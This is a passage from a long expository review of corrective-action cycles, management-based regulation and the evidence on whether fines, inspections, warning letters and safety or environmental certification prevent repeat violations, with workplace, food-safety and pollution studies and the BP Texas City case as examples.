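Adding an audible alarm ranks as a weaker action because even a perfectly redesigned alarm depends on a nurse being near enough to hear it and respond, whereas the charging bracket largely removes the hazard. The ranking comes from engineering experience and doesn't show whether the team found the right cause. If the battery was defective, for example, a charging bracket would not help.

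### Testing the fix and checking it later

Before the manufacturer releases the new software, its engineers should show that it removes the cause without creating a new hazard. Under the FDA's old guide, inspectors were supposed to look for evidence of both effectiveness and side effects. For example, the louder alarm might drown out the one on the ventilator, or nurses might cover the speaker with tape. A test that only repeats the original accident in a quiet laboratory can miss both problems.

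The later check needs data from after the change and should end with a decision to close the case or try again. The Foundation distinguishes process measures, which show that someone carried out the action, from outcome measures, which show whether it worked. For a programme to make staff use hand gel, a process measure might be 95% compliance across 100 observed contacts with patients, and an outcome measure a 20% fall in infections passed on by staff. The Joint Commission accredits most US hospitals, and its *Guidelines for Development of Strong Corrective Actions* call for at least one measure of either kind for each action. A hospital can therefore meet the requirement by recording that every nurse attended the training, without checking whether the alarms became audible.

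The check also fails if it is done too early or if no particular person is responsible for it. The Foundation wants that responsibility to go to one named person rather than a committee. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), from the American hospital risk managers' society, advises a follow-up meeting within 60 days and audits to confirm that the change has lasted 12 to 18 months. If the failure was already rare, even 18 months without another one is weak evidence that the change worked, as the rule of three implies. The hospital can learn more by measuring something that happens every day, such as how long staff take to plug in a pump after its low-battery alarm sounds.

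Finally, the manufacturer has to ask where else the same cause might be present. Nobody may have complained about its feeding pump, but that pump may use the same alarm software. FDA inspectors used to pick a company's significant corrective actions and ask why it had not extended them further. This step is easy to skip because the case looks closed and another team is responsible for the feeding pump.

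### Where the cycle is a rule

Clause 10.2 of ISO 9001:2015 sets out most of this cycle. When an organisation fails to meet a requirement, it must control and correct the failure and deal with the consequences. It must then find the cause, check whether similar failures exist or could occur, and decide whether it needs to remove the cause. It must take any action needed, review whether the action worked, and keep records. The effort must be proportionate to the failure's effects, so a company may decide to correct a scratched casing without removing the cause.

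ISO 13485, the related standard for medical devices, is stricter. Clause 8.5.2 requires manufacturers to act without undue delay and to verify that the corrective action doesn't harm the safety or performance of the device. The standard became part of US law on 2 February 2026, when the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) took effect. The FDA had already required corrective action under its own 1996 rule. Under its new inspection programme, inspectors use the risks to patients to choose which requirements to examine in each of six areas, including change control and "measurement, analysis, and improvement".

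Whether the law requires a management system matters when comparing such systems with penalties. A company that neglects the steps in clause 10.2 of ISO 9001 may lose a certificate it chose to obtain, but an American pump manufacturer that neglects the same steps breaks the law and may receive a warning letter.

Aviation authorities require something broader, because they can't wait for crashes to learn from. The International Civil Aviation Organization divides an airline's safety management system into four parts:

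- **Safety policy:** Senior managers set objectives, name an executive who answers for safety, and state how staff can report hazards.
- **Safety risk management:** Before the airline opens a route to a mountain airport, for example, staff identify what could go wrong, estimate the risk and decide how to control it.
- **Safety assurance:** Staff use flight data, audits and reports to check whether those controls work in practice.
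- **Safety promotion:** The airline trains its staff and tells them what it has learned.

The corrective-action cycle falls mostly under safety assurance. It lacks the second part, in which people look for hazards before a new route or aircraft has produced any failures.

### When should a regulator require a plan?

In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash contrast two kinds of regulation. The first treats companies as "black boxes" that react to penalties, as Becker's model does, and the second directly targets how a company manages itself. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) worked out when the second kind makes sense.

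A regulator can step in in one of three ways. It can prescribe a technology, such as a particular valve. It can set a performance standard, such as a limit on emissions, and leave the method to the company. Or it can require the company to analyse its own hazards and plan how to control them, which is called management-based regulation. Prescribing technology works well when companies are alike and their methods change slowly, because one solution suits them all. Performance standards work well when the regulator can measure the result cheaply. Requiring a plan makes most sense when neither condition holds.

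Food safety is the clearest case for management systems. American meat inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but the meat sometimes has to leave for shops before the results arrive. Plants also differ too much for regulators to prescribe one method for all of them. US regulators therefore adopted Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, under which each company identifies the stages where contamination could occur, sets a limit for each, monitors it, and removes the cause when something exceeds the limit. Chemical plants pose a similar problem because accidents are too rare for a regulator to judge a plant by its record, and OSHA's chemical safety rule covered more than 25,000 facilities.

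Whether a company will plan without compulsion depends on what it expects to gain. Let *C* be the cost of planning and *M* the company's net gain from carrying out the plan. It learns *M* only by planning, so beforehand it has to go by the expected value, *E(M)*. Coglianese and Lazer derive four cases:

| | Carrying out the plan pays (*M* > 0) | Carrying it out does not pay (*M* < 0) |
|---|---|---|
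| **Planning looks worthwhile (*E(M)* > *C*)** | No requirement needed | Require companies to carry out their plans |
| **Planning does not look worthwhile (*E(M)* < *C*)** | Require planning only | Require both |

Massachusetts has relied on the "planning only" case. Its law requires large users of toxic chemicals to study how to use less, but not to follow their own plans. In one survey, about 80% of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they had identified. In the bottom right case, a company has no reason of its own to look for hazards or to fix them, and Coglianese and Lazer think this case is the most common.

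Requiring companies only to carry out the plans they choose to make can discourage them from planning. Suppose a company sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million. The expected gain is $100,000, so the company will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose planning also has a 10% chance of revealing a hazard that the regulator would force the company to fix for $2 million. Planning then has an expected loss of $100,000, so the company is better off not planning. A pump manufacturer could make the same calculation about investigating its complaints, so rules on corrective action have to require the investigation as well as the fix.

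### Plans that exist only on paper

The main objection to management systems is that a company can write an excellent plan, satisfy an auditor and carry on as before. It may even leave hazards out of the plan. Management-based regulation relies on companies knowing their own risks better than inspectors do, but Coglianese and Lazer point out that companies can most easily hide the hazards only an expert would find.

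The early years of the food rules partly supported this worry. The FDA inspected fish processors once a year and looked at a single product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so inspectors could only read the paperwork. Three years in, most processors still had plans that broke the rules. Meat plants had government inspectors on site continuously, but they lacked the expertise to judge a plant's plan and could check only whether the plant followed it. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44, and in 42 of them the hazard analysis was incomplete. Its inspectors also recorded repeat violations inconsistently, partly because the department had never defined what counted as a repeat.

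These figures show a slightly different problem from the one in the objection. Many of the plans were poor even as documents, and for years nobody qualified had read them. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review every plan.

Regulators can catch bad plans early by requiring approval before companies use them, as Canada did for fish processors, but this takes staff that the FDA did not have. More specific rules also help, because an inspector can hardly tell whether a company has considered "appropriate" technologies, which is what Massachusetts required. But rules that are too detailed take away companies' freedom to find their own solutions.

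Inspectors can compare a company's records with what they see to find out whether it follows its plan. How often they need to visit depends on what they are checking. A yearly visit is enough to confirm that a plant has installed a refrigerator, but not that it keeps its worktops clean, because it may clean them only when it expects an inspector. Private auditors can do some of this work, though the companies that pay them would usually prefer lenient ones. These checks also need penalties behind them, because a company that loses nothing when an inspector finds an empty plan has little reason to write a better one.

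Regulators can also test the product. The Department of Agriculture combined its planning rules with limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli*, which a plant cannot meet with paperwork. In its samples, *Salmonella* became 10% to 60% less common after the new rules, depending on the type of meat, even though many plants' hazard analyses were incomplete. This before-and-after comparison had no control group and can't separate the effect of the plans from the effect of the limits.

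## Have fines and warning letters reduced repeat violations?

Workplace safety offers the most evidence, because governments have inspected and fined employers for decades and insurers keep records of injuries. In *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety*, Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) screened 11,947 references and kept 43 studies of laws, inspections, penalties and advice. Their summary for Washington State, *Policy Can Improve Occupational Health and Safety* (2016), reports strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. It also covers consultation, in which an official advises an employer on safety without issuing fines, and reports strong evidence, with some exceptions, that this has no effect on injuries.

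Other accounts describe these findings differently. AWCBC, the association of Canada's workers' compensation boards, called the evidence on inspections without penalties strong. The Institute for Work & Health, where Tompa was a senior scientist, kept the moderate grade but was more tentative about consultation, saying the team had found no evidence of an impact. Tompa wanted more research on whether consultation would work if employers received more of it than in these studies.

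Mischke and colleagues (2013) were much more cautious in *Inspections to prevent occupational diseases and injuries*, a review published by Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. They covered 23 studies and concluded that the effect of fines was uncertain. They rated the evidence as low to very low quality and found no usable studies of warnings.

The two teams differed mainly in how they judged evidence. They finished their searches within six months of each other, so newer research doesn't explain the disagreement. Tompa's team gave a high grade when several studies of good quality agreed. Mischke's team put more weight on whether a study's design could rule out other explanations. Most of the studies had only observed what happened at workplaces that inspectors had chosen to visit or fine, and such studies can agree and still be wrong if they share the same bias. The Cochrane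 review included only two randomized trials, covering 1,414 workplaces in total. After a year, one trial found similar injury rates with and without inspections, and the other found similar levels of physical strain. A less rigorous study with a longer follow-up found that inspections reduced injuries by 23%.

*Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) added research published up to 2024. Across the twelve pooled injury studies, inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury, with a margin of error from 3% to 43%. In the newer injury studies alone, the reduction was 11%. The risk of breaking safety rules was 32% lower, but the margin of error just included no effect. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so the averages are a poor guide to what an inspection will achieve in a particular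 place.

### Separating the fine from the inspection

An inspection can prevent injuries even if nobody pays a fine. The inspector may point out a hazard the owner hadn't noticed, or the owner may tidy up before the visit. To measure what the fine adds, researchers would have to compare fined and unfined workplaces with the same violation. There is little research of any kind on this. Bondebjerg, Filges and colleagues (2023) mapped the field in *Occupational health and safety regulatory interventions to improve the work environment* and found 21 studies of inspections but only five of sanctions.

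*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012), the best-known study of inspections, compared 409 California workplaces that Cal/OSHA had inspected at random with 409 similar workplaces that it had not. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%, relative to the comparison group. The inspected firms did not lose jobs or sales.

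Even this study wasn't a true randomized trial. The researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn the workplaces, so they built a comparison group by matching on industry, region and other characteristics. Some of the matched firms may have been on the list but not visited because an inspector decided against it. For this reason, CLEAR, the US Labor Department's clearinghouse for research on labor policy, rates the study's causal evidence as moderate. In CLEAR's 2014 synthesis, it was the only inspection study with at least that rating and strong relevance to current practice. But the study can't show what fines contribute, because it measures the effect of the whole visit, including any fines, advice and fear it caused.

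In *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections on manufacturing injury*, Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012) examined inspections with and without penalties separately. They linked OSHA's records to injury claims from manufacturers in Pennsylvania between 1998 and 2005. In the two years after an inspection with a penalty, injuries fell by an average of 19% to 24% a year. They found no such fall after inspections without a penalty, or at workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees.

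The Pennsylvania study doesn't establish that the fines themselves reduced injuries. OSHA must fine an employer for any violation that it classifies as serious, so inspectors usually found nothing serious if they issued no penalty. Suppose inspectors visit 100 plants. At 60 they find an unguarded saw, fine the owner and require a guard. At the other 40 they find only a missing notice. Injuries would then fall at the 60 plants and stay the same at the other 40, even if the guards prevented all the injuries and the fines made no difference. CLEAR's *OSHA Enforcement* gives the study a low rating for causal evidence.

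The estimates also vary widely over time. Gray and Mendeloff (2004), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, found that an inspection with a penalty reduced injuries by about 15% in 1979–85, 8% in 1987–91 and a statistically insignificant 1% in 1992–98. They couldn't explain the decline. Haviland and colleagues found a large effect in data starting around the end of this period, and nobody has a good explanation for that recovery either.

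Researchers can estimate the effect of a fine somewhat better by comparing large fines with small ones. Schubert and colleagues cite studies in which high penalties improved safety and low ones did not. However, a US study found that lower death rates were associated with inspections and consultation rather than with higher average penalties. Schubert and colleagues also cite two studies in which employers took more safety measures when a consultation session for managers followed the inspection. Consultation may therefore be useful alongside enforcement even if it does little by itself.

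### Publicity as a penalty

In 2009, OSHA began issuing a press release whenever violations led to a fine of at least $40,000. It sent the releases to local media and trade publications, as Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* reported. The cutoff happened to create a useful comparison. A plant fined $39,000 and a plant fined $41,000 probably broke similar rules, and both were inspected and fined, but only the second got a press release.

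*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff to measure the effect of the publicity alone. After OSHA publicized one facility's violations, other facilities complied better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers wanted to avoid costly reactions from their workers. According to an American Economic Association article, such publicity may become less effective as unions and local newspapers decline.

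Only Johnson's study separates the effect of publicity from that of the inspection, and none of the three isolates the effect of the fine. Johnson studied general deterrence, and the abstract reports the press release's effect only on other facilities, although according to Safety+Health it also improved the offending employer's own compliance. A company that has already appeared in the local paper may behave differently from one that fears appearing there.

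### Fines for polluters

Researchers can count water pollution violations more reliably than safety violations. Large American plants must measure what they discharge into rivers and report it regularly, so a violation can appear in the records even if no inspector visits. A plant could falsify its reports, but that is a crime.

In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), Shimshack and Ward used these reports to study pulp and paper mills. They estimated that one additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of this reduction came from what they call the regulator's reputation. When mills saw the regulator fine a neighbour, they concluded that it might fine them too. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

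When general deterrence is this strong, comparing a fined company with nearby companies can hide the effect of the fine. If a regulator fined one mill and violations fell by two-thirds at every mill in the state, from three a year to one, a researcher who compared the fined mill with its neighbours would find no difference and conclude that the fine had achieved nothing. But the fined mill did improve, which is what matters to a regulator that wants to know whether it will offend again.

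Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) looked more directly at repeat violators in *Escalation of Scrutiny*. Under US air pollution law, the Environmental Protection Agency can designate a plant with serious or repeated violations a "high priority violator". The plant then faces closer scrutiny and higher fines until it resolves its violations, often by investing in better pollution controls. The researchers modeled this process, using plants' investment decisions to estimate the burden of fines, scrutiny and new equipment. When they simulated the agency no longer treating repeat offenders more harshly, with fines held constant, the damage from pollution rose by 164%.

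The result supports higher penalties for repeat violations, but it comes from a simulation, and the prediction is untested because the agency has never stopped escalating penalties. The model also assumes that plants weigh future fines against the cost of equipment, so it doesn't cover managers who don't make that calculation. When the policy works, it is because the fine motivates the plant to change its equipment, and the plant already has a good idea of what it needs to buy.

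### Letters without a fine

A company that receives an FDA warning letter usually has 15 working days to explain how it will correct the violations. Since 2009, the FDA has issued a close-out letter when it is satisfied that the company has made the corrections. This is useful follow-up, but it doesn't show whether the corrections lasted.

There appears to be no controlled study of whether FDA warning letters prevent repeat violations. Such a study would be hard to design because the FDA sends letters after bad inspections, and some companies would do better at the next inspection anyway because of regression to the mean. The natural comparison group would be companies that had equally bad inspections but got no letter, and these are hard to find because a letter is the FDA's usual response.

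*Recalls, Availability, and Content of Dietary Supplements Following FDA Warning Letters* (Cohen et al., 2022) examines 31 supplements that the FDA had found to contain prohibited ingredients. Nine were still on sale an average of six years after the letters. Tests found at least one prohibited ingredient in five of those nine, so the letters had not solved the problem for at least five products. The makers had recalled only one of the 31. Because the study had no comparison group, we can't tell whether the letters caused the other products to disappear or whether they would have been discontinued anyway.

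Supplement makers are a hard test because they can sell most products without the FDA's approval and may have little reputation to protect. Medical device makers have more to lose. Boston Scientific, which makes heart stents, received warning letters about three of its sites in 2005. In January 2006, the FDA sent a fourth letter to the whole company, calling its plan to correct the earlier problems inadequate. This time the FDA also warned that it might not approve new high-risk devices affected by the problems until the company had fixed them. It found the company in substantial compliance in October 2008, almost three years later. The earlier letters had not been enough, and the threat to new products probably helped, but this is only one company, and we can't know how it would have responded to a fourth letter without the threat.

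Evidence from other fields doesn't fill the gap, so a regulator that relies on warning letters is relying mostly on theory. CLEAR lists a study of OSHA notifications, with and without an inspection to follow, but rates its causal evidence as low. Shimshack and Ward found no detectable effect from sanctions without a fine, although those sanctions included more than letters.

### BP's refinery in Texas City

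The most expensive example of a hazard that remained in place after a penalty comes from BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas. On 23 March 2005, workers there were restarting a unit that makes a component of petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a tall tower for more than three hours without draining any. A faulty instrument showed the level falling when it was rising, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid overflowed into a drum with a chimney-like stack open to the air, shot out of the top and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded.

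Fifteen people died and 180 were injured. Those who died were in or near temporary trailers that BP had allowed contractors to place close to the unit.

*Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) presents the US Chemical Safety Board's findings on a 2005 refinery explosion. The board investigates chemical accidents but cannot impose fines. People at the refinery had known for years that open stacks were dangerous, and the stack involved in the explosion had already had eight serious releases of flammable material. In 1992, when Amoco owned the site, OSHA cited a similar drum and stack there as unsafe. OSHA withdrew the citation as part of a settlement, and Amoco did not connect the drum to a flare, which would have safely burned off escaping vapour.

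In September 2005, OSHA fined BP $21.3 million for more than 300 violations, then the largest penalty in the agency's history. BP made about $22 billion in profit that year, so the fine equaled roughly eight hours of earnings. BP also agreed to correct the hazards over the next four years.

Near the end of the four years, OSHA sent inspectors to check. In October 2009, it proposed a further $87.4 million in penalties. Of this, $56.7 million was for 270 cases in which it said BP had failed to correct hazards covered by the earlier agreement. The other $30.7 million was for 439 new wilful violations, many of them in the systems that relieve dangerous pressure. BP contested the penalties and denied breaking the agreement. In 2010, it settled the penalties for uncorrected hazards by paying $50.6 million and committing at least $500 million to safety at the refinery. In 2012, it agreed to pay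 about $13 million to settle most of the new violations.

The tower never exploded again, but if OSHA was right, hundreds of hazards it had already penalized the company for were still there four years later, and any of them could have contributed to another accident. In some ways this is worse than a recurrence, because it would mean the company had not finished correcting the original failure.

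The size of the 2005 fine may be part of the explanation, since BP could easily afford it. But even after a much larger fine, someone would still have had to calculate which of the refinery's many relief valves were too small and replace them, and someone outside the company would have had to check the work before four years had passed. The fine may still have helped, since BP spent heavily on the refinery after the explosion and might have spent less without OSHA's pressure.

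### Does the same violation come back?

Most of the studies so far counted injuries or violations in general rather than repeat violations. Injuries can fall because a plant has fixed one hazard and left another, and the number of violations can fall while the most dangerous one remains. *The role of inspection sequence in compliance* (Ko, Mendeloff and Gray, 2010) examined 549,398 OSHA inspections and found that the total number of violations fell by 28% to 48% after a plant's first inspection. A plant that goes from ten violations to six has improved by 40%, but the six may include several of the original ten.

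Mendeloff, Gray and colleagues measured repeat violations directly in *The re-occurrence of violations in occupational safety and health administration inspections* (2021). They took 23,499 inspections of manufacturing plants between 1992 and 2002 that had found a serious violation of any of 91 common rules. They checked every planned, complaint and follow-up inspection of the same plants over the next ten years to see whether inspectors had cited the same rule again.

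OSHA's statistics suggest that companies rarely repeat a violation or fail to correct it after being cited. Between 1992 and 2012, only about one violation in 250 was a failure to correct an earlier one, the charge that BP faced, and only 1.5% were officially "repeat" violations. But for most of that period, OSHA counted a violation as a repeat only if it came within three years. Inspectors may also label an uncorrected violation a repeat because it is harder to prove that the company never fixed it.

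Mendeloff and colleagues found that inspectors cited the typical rule again in 4.0% of all later inspections. But many of these inspections were unlikely to find a repeat violation. An inspector responding to a noise complaint may not look at the saws, and a specialist in chemical exposure may not spot a missing machine guard. When the researchers counted only planned inspections by the right kind of specialist, the typical rate nearly doubled to 7.6%, and it was above 10% for a third of the rules.

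| Rule that the plant had broken before | Share of later planned inspections that found it broken again |
|---|---|
| Guard dangerous parts of machines (general rule) | 35.9% |
| Keep dust below the legal limit | 30.9% |
| Regularly check the procedures for cutting power before repairs | 21.3% |
| Put railings on raised platforms | 18.8% |
| Have a written plan for informing workers about chemicals | 13.4% |
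| Keep floors clean and dry | 11.8% |

These are rates per inspection, so a plant inspected several times is more likely to have at least one repeat. The rates rose in the first few years, mostly in health inspections, then stayed fairly steady for the rest of the ten years. A plant that passes its first reinspection may therefore still fail a later one.

A plant can break the same rule twice without repeating the same failure. For example, it might break the general rule on machine guards with a woodworking machine in 1995 and with a metal press in 2001. These are the same type of violation, even if the plant completely fixed the first machine. They could still share a cause, such as nobody checking new machines for guards before workers use them. OSHA's records don't contain enough information to tell whether they do.

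The study found little evidence that a larger fine for a violation prevents that violation from recurring. In both planned and complaint inspections, plants that had paid larger fines for breaking a safety rule were mostly 20% to 30% more likely to break it again than plants that had paid the smallest fines. For health rules, there was no clear relationship. Mendeloff and colleagues suspect that this is partly because inspectors read a plant's file before they visit and may look harder for a violation that drew a large fine last time. The fines were also small, averaging about $1,900 in 2012 dollars.

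Fines for a plant's other violations in the same inspection seem to have mattered more. Plants in the top fifth, which had paid more than about $20,000 for those other violations, were less likely to break the original rule again than plants in the bottom fifth. The difference was 45% in planned health inspections, 24% in safety inspections after a complaint and 80% in health inspections after a complaint. Planned safety inspections showed no effect. Managers may ignore a $2,000 fine but start paying attention to safety in general when the total reaches $20,000. However, because OSHA fines every serious violation, the study can only compare larger fines with smaller ones, and it can't show how many violations would have returned without any fines.

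The likelihood of a repeat violation also depends on what the rule requires. Across all inspections, plants were less likely to repeat violations of rules about written plans than of rules about training, and more likely to repeat violations involving housekeeping and machine guards. This makes sense because a plan only has to be written once, while a floor gets dirty every day. A low repeat rate for paperwork violations is therefore weak evidence that a workplace has become safer.

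Finally, a company can repeat a violation at another site, which a study of individual plants would miss. Schubert and colleagues describe US research in which companies that had committed violations in one state later committed fewer there and more in other states. A separate study found that inspecting one of a company's sites did not necessarily make its other sites safer. A regulator that checks only the site it fined could therefore conclude that the penalty had worked while the company was breaking the same rule in another state.

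## Have management systems reduced failures?

A company that corrects a violation without fixing its cause may repeat it, for example by putting a guard on one machine and then buying another without one. Management systems are meant to prevent such repeats, but researchers rarely check whether they do. Like most researchers who study fines, those who study management systems count injuries, pollution or violations in general, rather than repeats of the same failure.

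Most of the evidence concerns companies that chose to have their management systems certified. These companies may have fewer failures because careful companies seek certification, because the management systems prevent failures, or both. The studies differ mainly in how well they separate these explanations.

### Safety certificates

The British Standards Institution published OHSAS 18001 in 1999, and it became the main international standard for managing health and safety at work. The newer ISO 45001 is based on it. OHSAS 18001 requires certified companies to follow certain procedures but sets no limit on injuries.

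The large study most favourable to management systems is Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, which linked certification records to injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics for 1995 to 2016. The records covered just over 1,300 American certifications, according to a podcast about the study, *Organisational benefits of having a certified occupational health safety management system*. Sites that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable sites. Certification then reduced injury and illness cases by an estimated 20%, and those requiring a job change or restricted duties by 24%.

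The researchers matched certified sites with similar uncertified ones and compared how much each group changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose injuries per 100 workers fall from 5.0 to 3.6 at the certified sites and from 5.0 to 4.5 at the matched sites. The matched sites show what would probably have happened without certification, so the estimated effect is the 20% gap between 4.5 and 3.6, not the full 28% fall. The method removes any fixed difference between careful and careless companies, but not a change that coincides with certification, such as a new plant manager who would have made the site safer anyway.

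A Danish study of the same standard found no such benefit. Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, compared 805 certified workplaces with 12,297 matched ones between 2010 and 2018. Three years after certification, the risk of a severe accident was 15% lower at the certified workplaces, but it had already been 14% lower two years before certification, so almost all of the difference existed beforehand.

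Dyreborg and colleagues offer two explanations. Safer workplaces may be more likely to seek certification, or workplaces may improve while they prepare for it. In the second case, the management system did help, but before certification. The margin of error around the 15% runs from 3% to 25%, so the study could also have missed a modest further improvement.

It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. The Danish study focused on severe accidents while the American estimate covers all recorded cases, but this doesn't explain the difference, because the Danish study also found no fall in total reportable accidents. The American injury figures come from a survey of employers and the Danish ones from an insurance register, which is some reason to trust the Danish result more. American sites may also have had more room to improve.

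Certification does not guarantee even basic protection. In October 2009, a Danish worker lost his hand in an unguarded machine a few weeks after his employer received OHSAS 18001 certification. The certification body had failed to notice in its audit that the company's system did not ensure basic safety.

In Spain, the selection effect may be reversed. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a government survey in which managers at 5,147 firms reported their firms' accidents over the previous two years.

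| Accidents per 1,000 employees | 1,898 certified firms | 3,249 uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Certified firms did far worse on fatal accidents, the only measure with a statistically significant difference. This doesn't show that certification causes deaths. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues found that certificates were more common in dangerous industries, where firms are under more pressure to show that they take safety seriously. Some of the accidents may also have happened before the firm obtained its certificate, and a death is a strong reason to seek one. A single survey can't separate these explanations from the effect of certification, so the Spanish figures are weak evidence of what certification achieves.

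Smaller studies have also had mixed results. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues describe one that found fewer accidents after certification among 149 Spanish firms and another that found no decrease at four Colombian petrochemical companies. A third compared six companies in Iran and found no significant effect, but a sample that small could have revealed only a very large one.

In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) studied 211 certified, publicly listed American manufacturers and found that safety improved more than expected. The gains were larger where production was complex and tightly coupled, so that trouble at one step quickly spread to the next. This fits the theory that a formal system helps most where no one person can keep track of the whole process.

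The standard may work only in some companies. *Making occupational health and safety management systems ‘work’* (2020), a review of OHSAS 18001, concludes that success requires particular combinations of circumstances and mechanisms inside the organisation. This is plausible and would explain the scattered results, but it is hard to disprove, because supporters of the standard can always blame a disappointing result on the company's circumstances.

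### A quality standard and injuries

ISO 9001 is about products rather than workers, but a company that documents how it does each job may notice dangerous practices. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared nearly 1,000 Californian companies, half of which had adopted the standard. Injury rates fell slightly among the adopters relative to matched companies that had not adopted it, but total injury costs did not fall. The adopters may have prevented mostly minor injuries, which cost little. Injury costs also vary greatly from year to year, because one serious accident can cost more than dozens of cuts and sprains, so a real reduction would be hard to detect.

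Levine and Toffel dealt with much of the selection problem by matching each of 471 adopters with a company that had similar injuries, size, wages, sales and job risks. But their checks found one imbalance. Among companies with a long enough record, injury costs in the years before adoption had risen by roughly 25% at the adopters and fallen by about 4% at the matched companies.

This could bias the result in either direction. If the adopters had been unlucky, their injuries would have fallen without ISO 9001, through regression to the mean. If their workplaces were becoming more dangerous, for example because they were growing quickly, the standard may have prevented a rise in injuries that the comparison doesn't show. The study is therefore decent evidence that ISO 9001 doesn't greatly improve workplace safety, and weak evidence that it helps a little.

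### Certificates and pollution

ISO 14001 applies the same approach to the environment. A factory reviews its environmental practices, makes a plan, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The standard doesn't limit how much the factory pollutes. The political scientists Potoski and Prakash called ISO 14001 a programme with a "weak sword", because it has little power to monitor or punish members who ignore it.

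*Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied over 3,000 American facilities and found that those certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* examined violations at 3,709 facilities, 151 of which had ISO 14001 certificates by the end of 2001. The average facility spent about 11% of 2000 and 2001 in violation of air pollution rules, and Potoski and Prakash estimated that certification reduced this time.

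To separate the effect of joining from differences in which facilities joined, Potoski and Prakash first predicted which would join, using characteristics such as size, industry and past violations, and then adjusted the comparison for that prediction. Their method relied partly on the assumption that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by making it more or less likely to join. They defend this by pointing out that American air rules mostly prescribe equipment and record-keeping rather than amounts of pollution. But a plant that emits more may have more equipment to maintain and more ways to break the rules. They report that their results don't depend on how they treat emissions in the model, which is reassuring. The timing is still a problem, because a plant certified late in 2001 counts as certified even though most of the violations they measured would have come earlier.

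The result did not hold in Mexico. Blackman (2011), in *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?*, examined 80,611 Mexican plants, of which 298 earned ISO 14001 certification between 1999 and 2009. A fine from the environmental regulator roughly doubled a plant's chance of becoming certified over the next three years. The programme therefore attracted plants that had been fined as well as clean ones, and the fines pushed some companies toward a management system.

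After certification, however, the regulator fined these plants as often as it fined similar plants without a certificate. Blackman had matched the two groups on past fines, size, industry, exports and other characteristics. Certified plants received about 2.3 fines per 100 plants per year. The study could have detected a difference only if the matched plants had received at least about 3.3, so it could have missed a reduction of up to 30%. (Blackman gives 42% because he divides the difference by the lower rate.) He also had no data on inspections. If inspectors visited certified plants more often, they would have found more of those plants' violations, which could have hidden a real improvement. He found the same result among large manufacturers, which the regulator deliberately targets, but inspectors could still have treated certified plants differently within that group.

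Blackman also reviews earlier research from richer countries, and one finding helps explain the confusion. King and colleagues found that toxic emissions from American plants fell when the plants adopted an environmental management system, but that certifying the system to ISO 14001 brought no further reduction. If that is right, many uncertified plants in other studies may have had working systems of their own, and comparing them with certified plants would understate the effect of management systems. A Canadian study of pulp and paper mills found that certified mills discharged more of some water pollutants. National law also seems to matter. Potoski and Prakash (2014), in *Global Private Regimes, Domestic Public Law*, found that the standard's effect on pollution depended on how strict a country's own regulations were.

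### When the law requires the system

A legal requirement removes much of the selection problem, because legislators rather than companies decide who must have a management system. Fourteen American states passed laws requiring companies that use toxic chemicals to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing the risk. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, evaluated these laws by comparing plants in states with and without them. Because careless managers have to plan too, the comparison is less likely to reflect managers' attitudes. It may still reflect other differences between the states, since voters who demand planning laws may also demand cleaner factories in other ways.

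*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* used a database of state pollution-prevention programmes to compare what individual plants released as states adopted the programmes in different years. It found strong evidence that such programmes can change how much toxic pollution plants release, and a significant effect from the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990.

Results of this kind could be misleading for two reasons. Factories report their own toxic releases, and a factory that studies its processes for the first time may discover leaks it had never counted, so its reported pollution could rise while its real pollution fell. The benefit may also fade. A first plan is likely to target the cheapest improvements, such as a lid for a tank of solvent, leaving less for the next plan to improve. A study that follows factories for only two years would miss the decline.

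In food safety, researchers can use laboratory tests of the meat instead of relying on the company's own figures. But the fall in *Salmonella* at American meat plants can't be credited to their hazard-control plans alone, because the plants also faced limits on bacteria. To isolate the effect of planning, researchers would need to compare plants that faced the same limits but started planning at different times.

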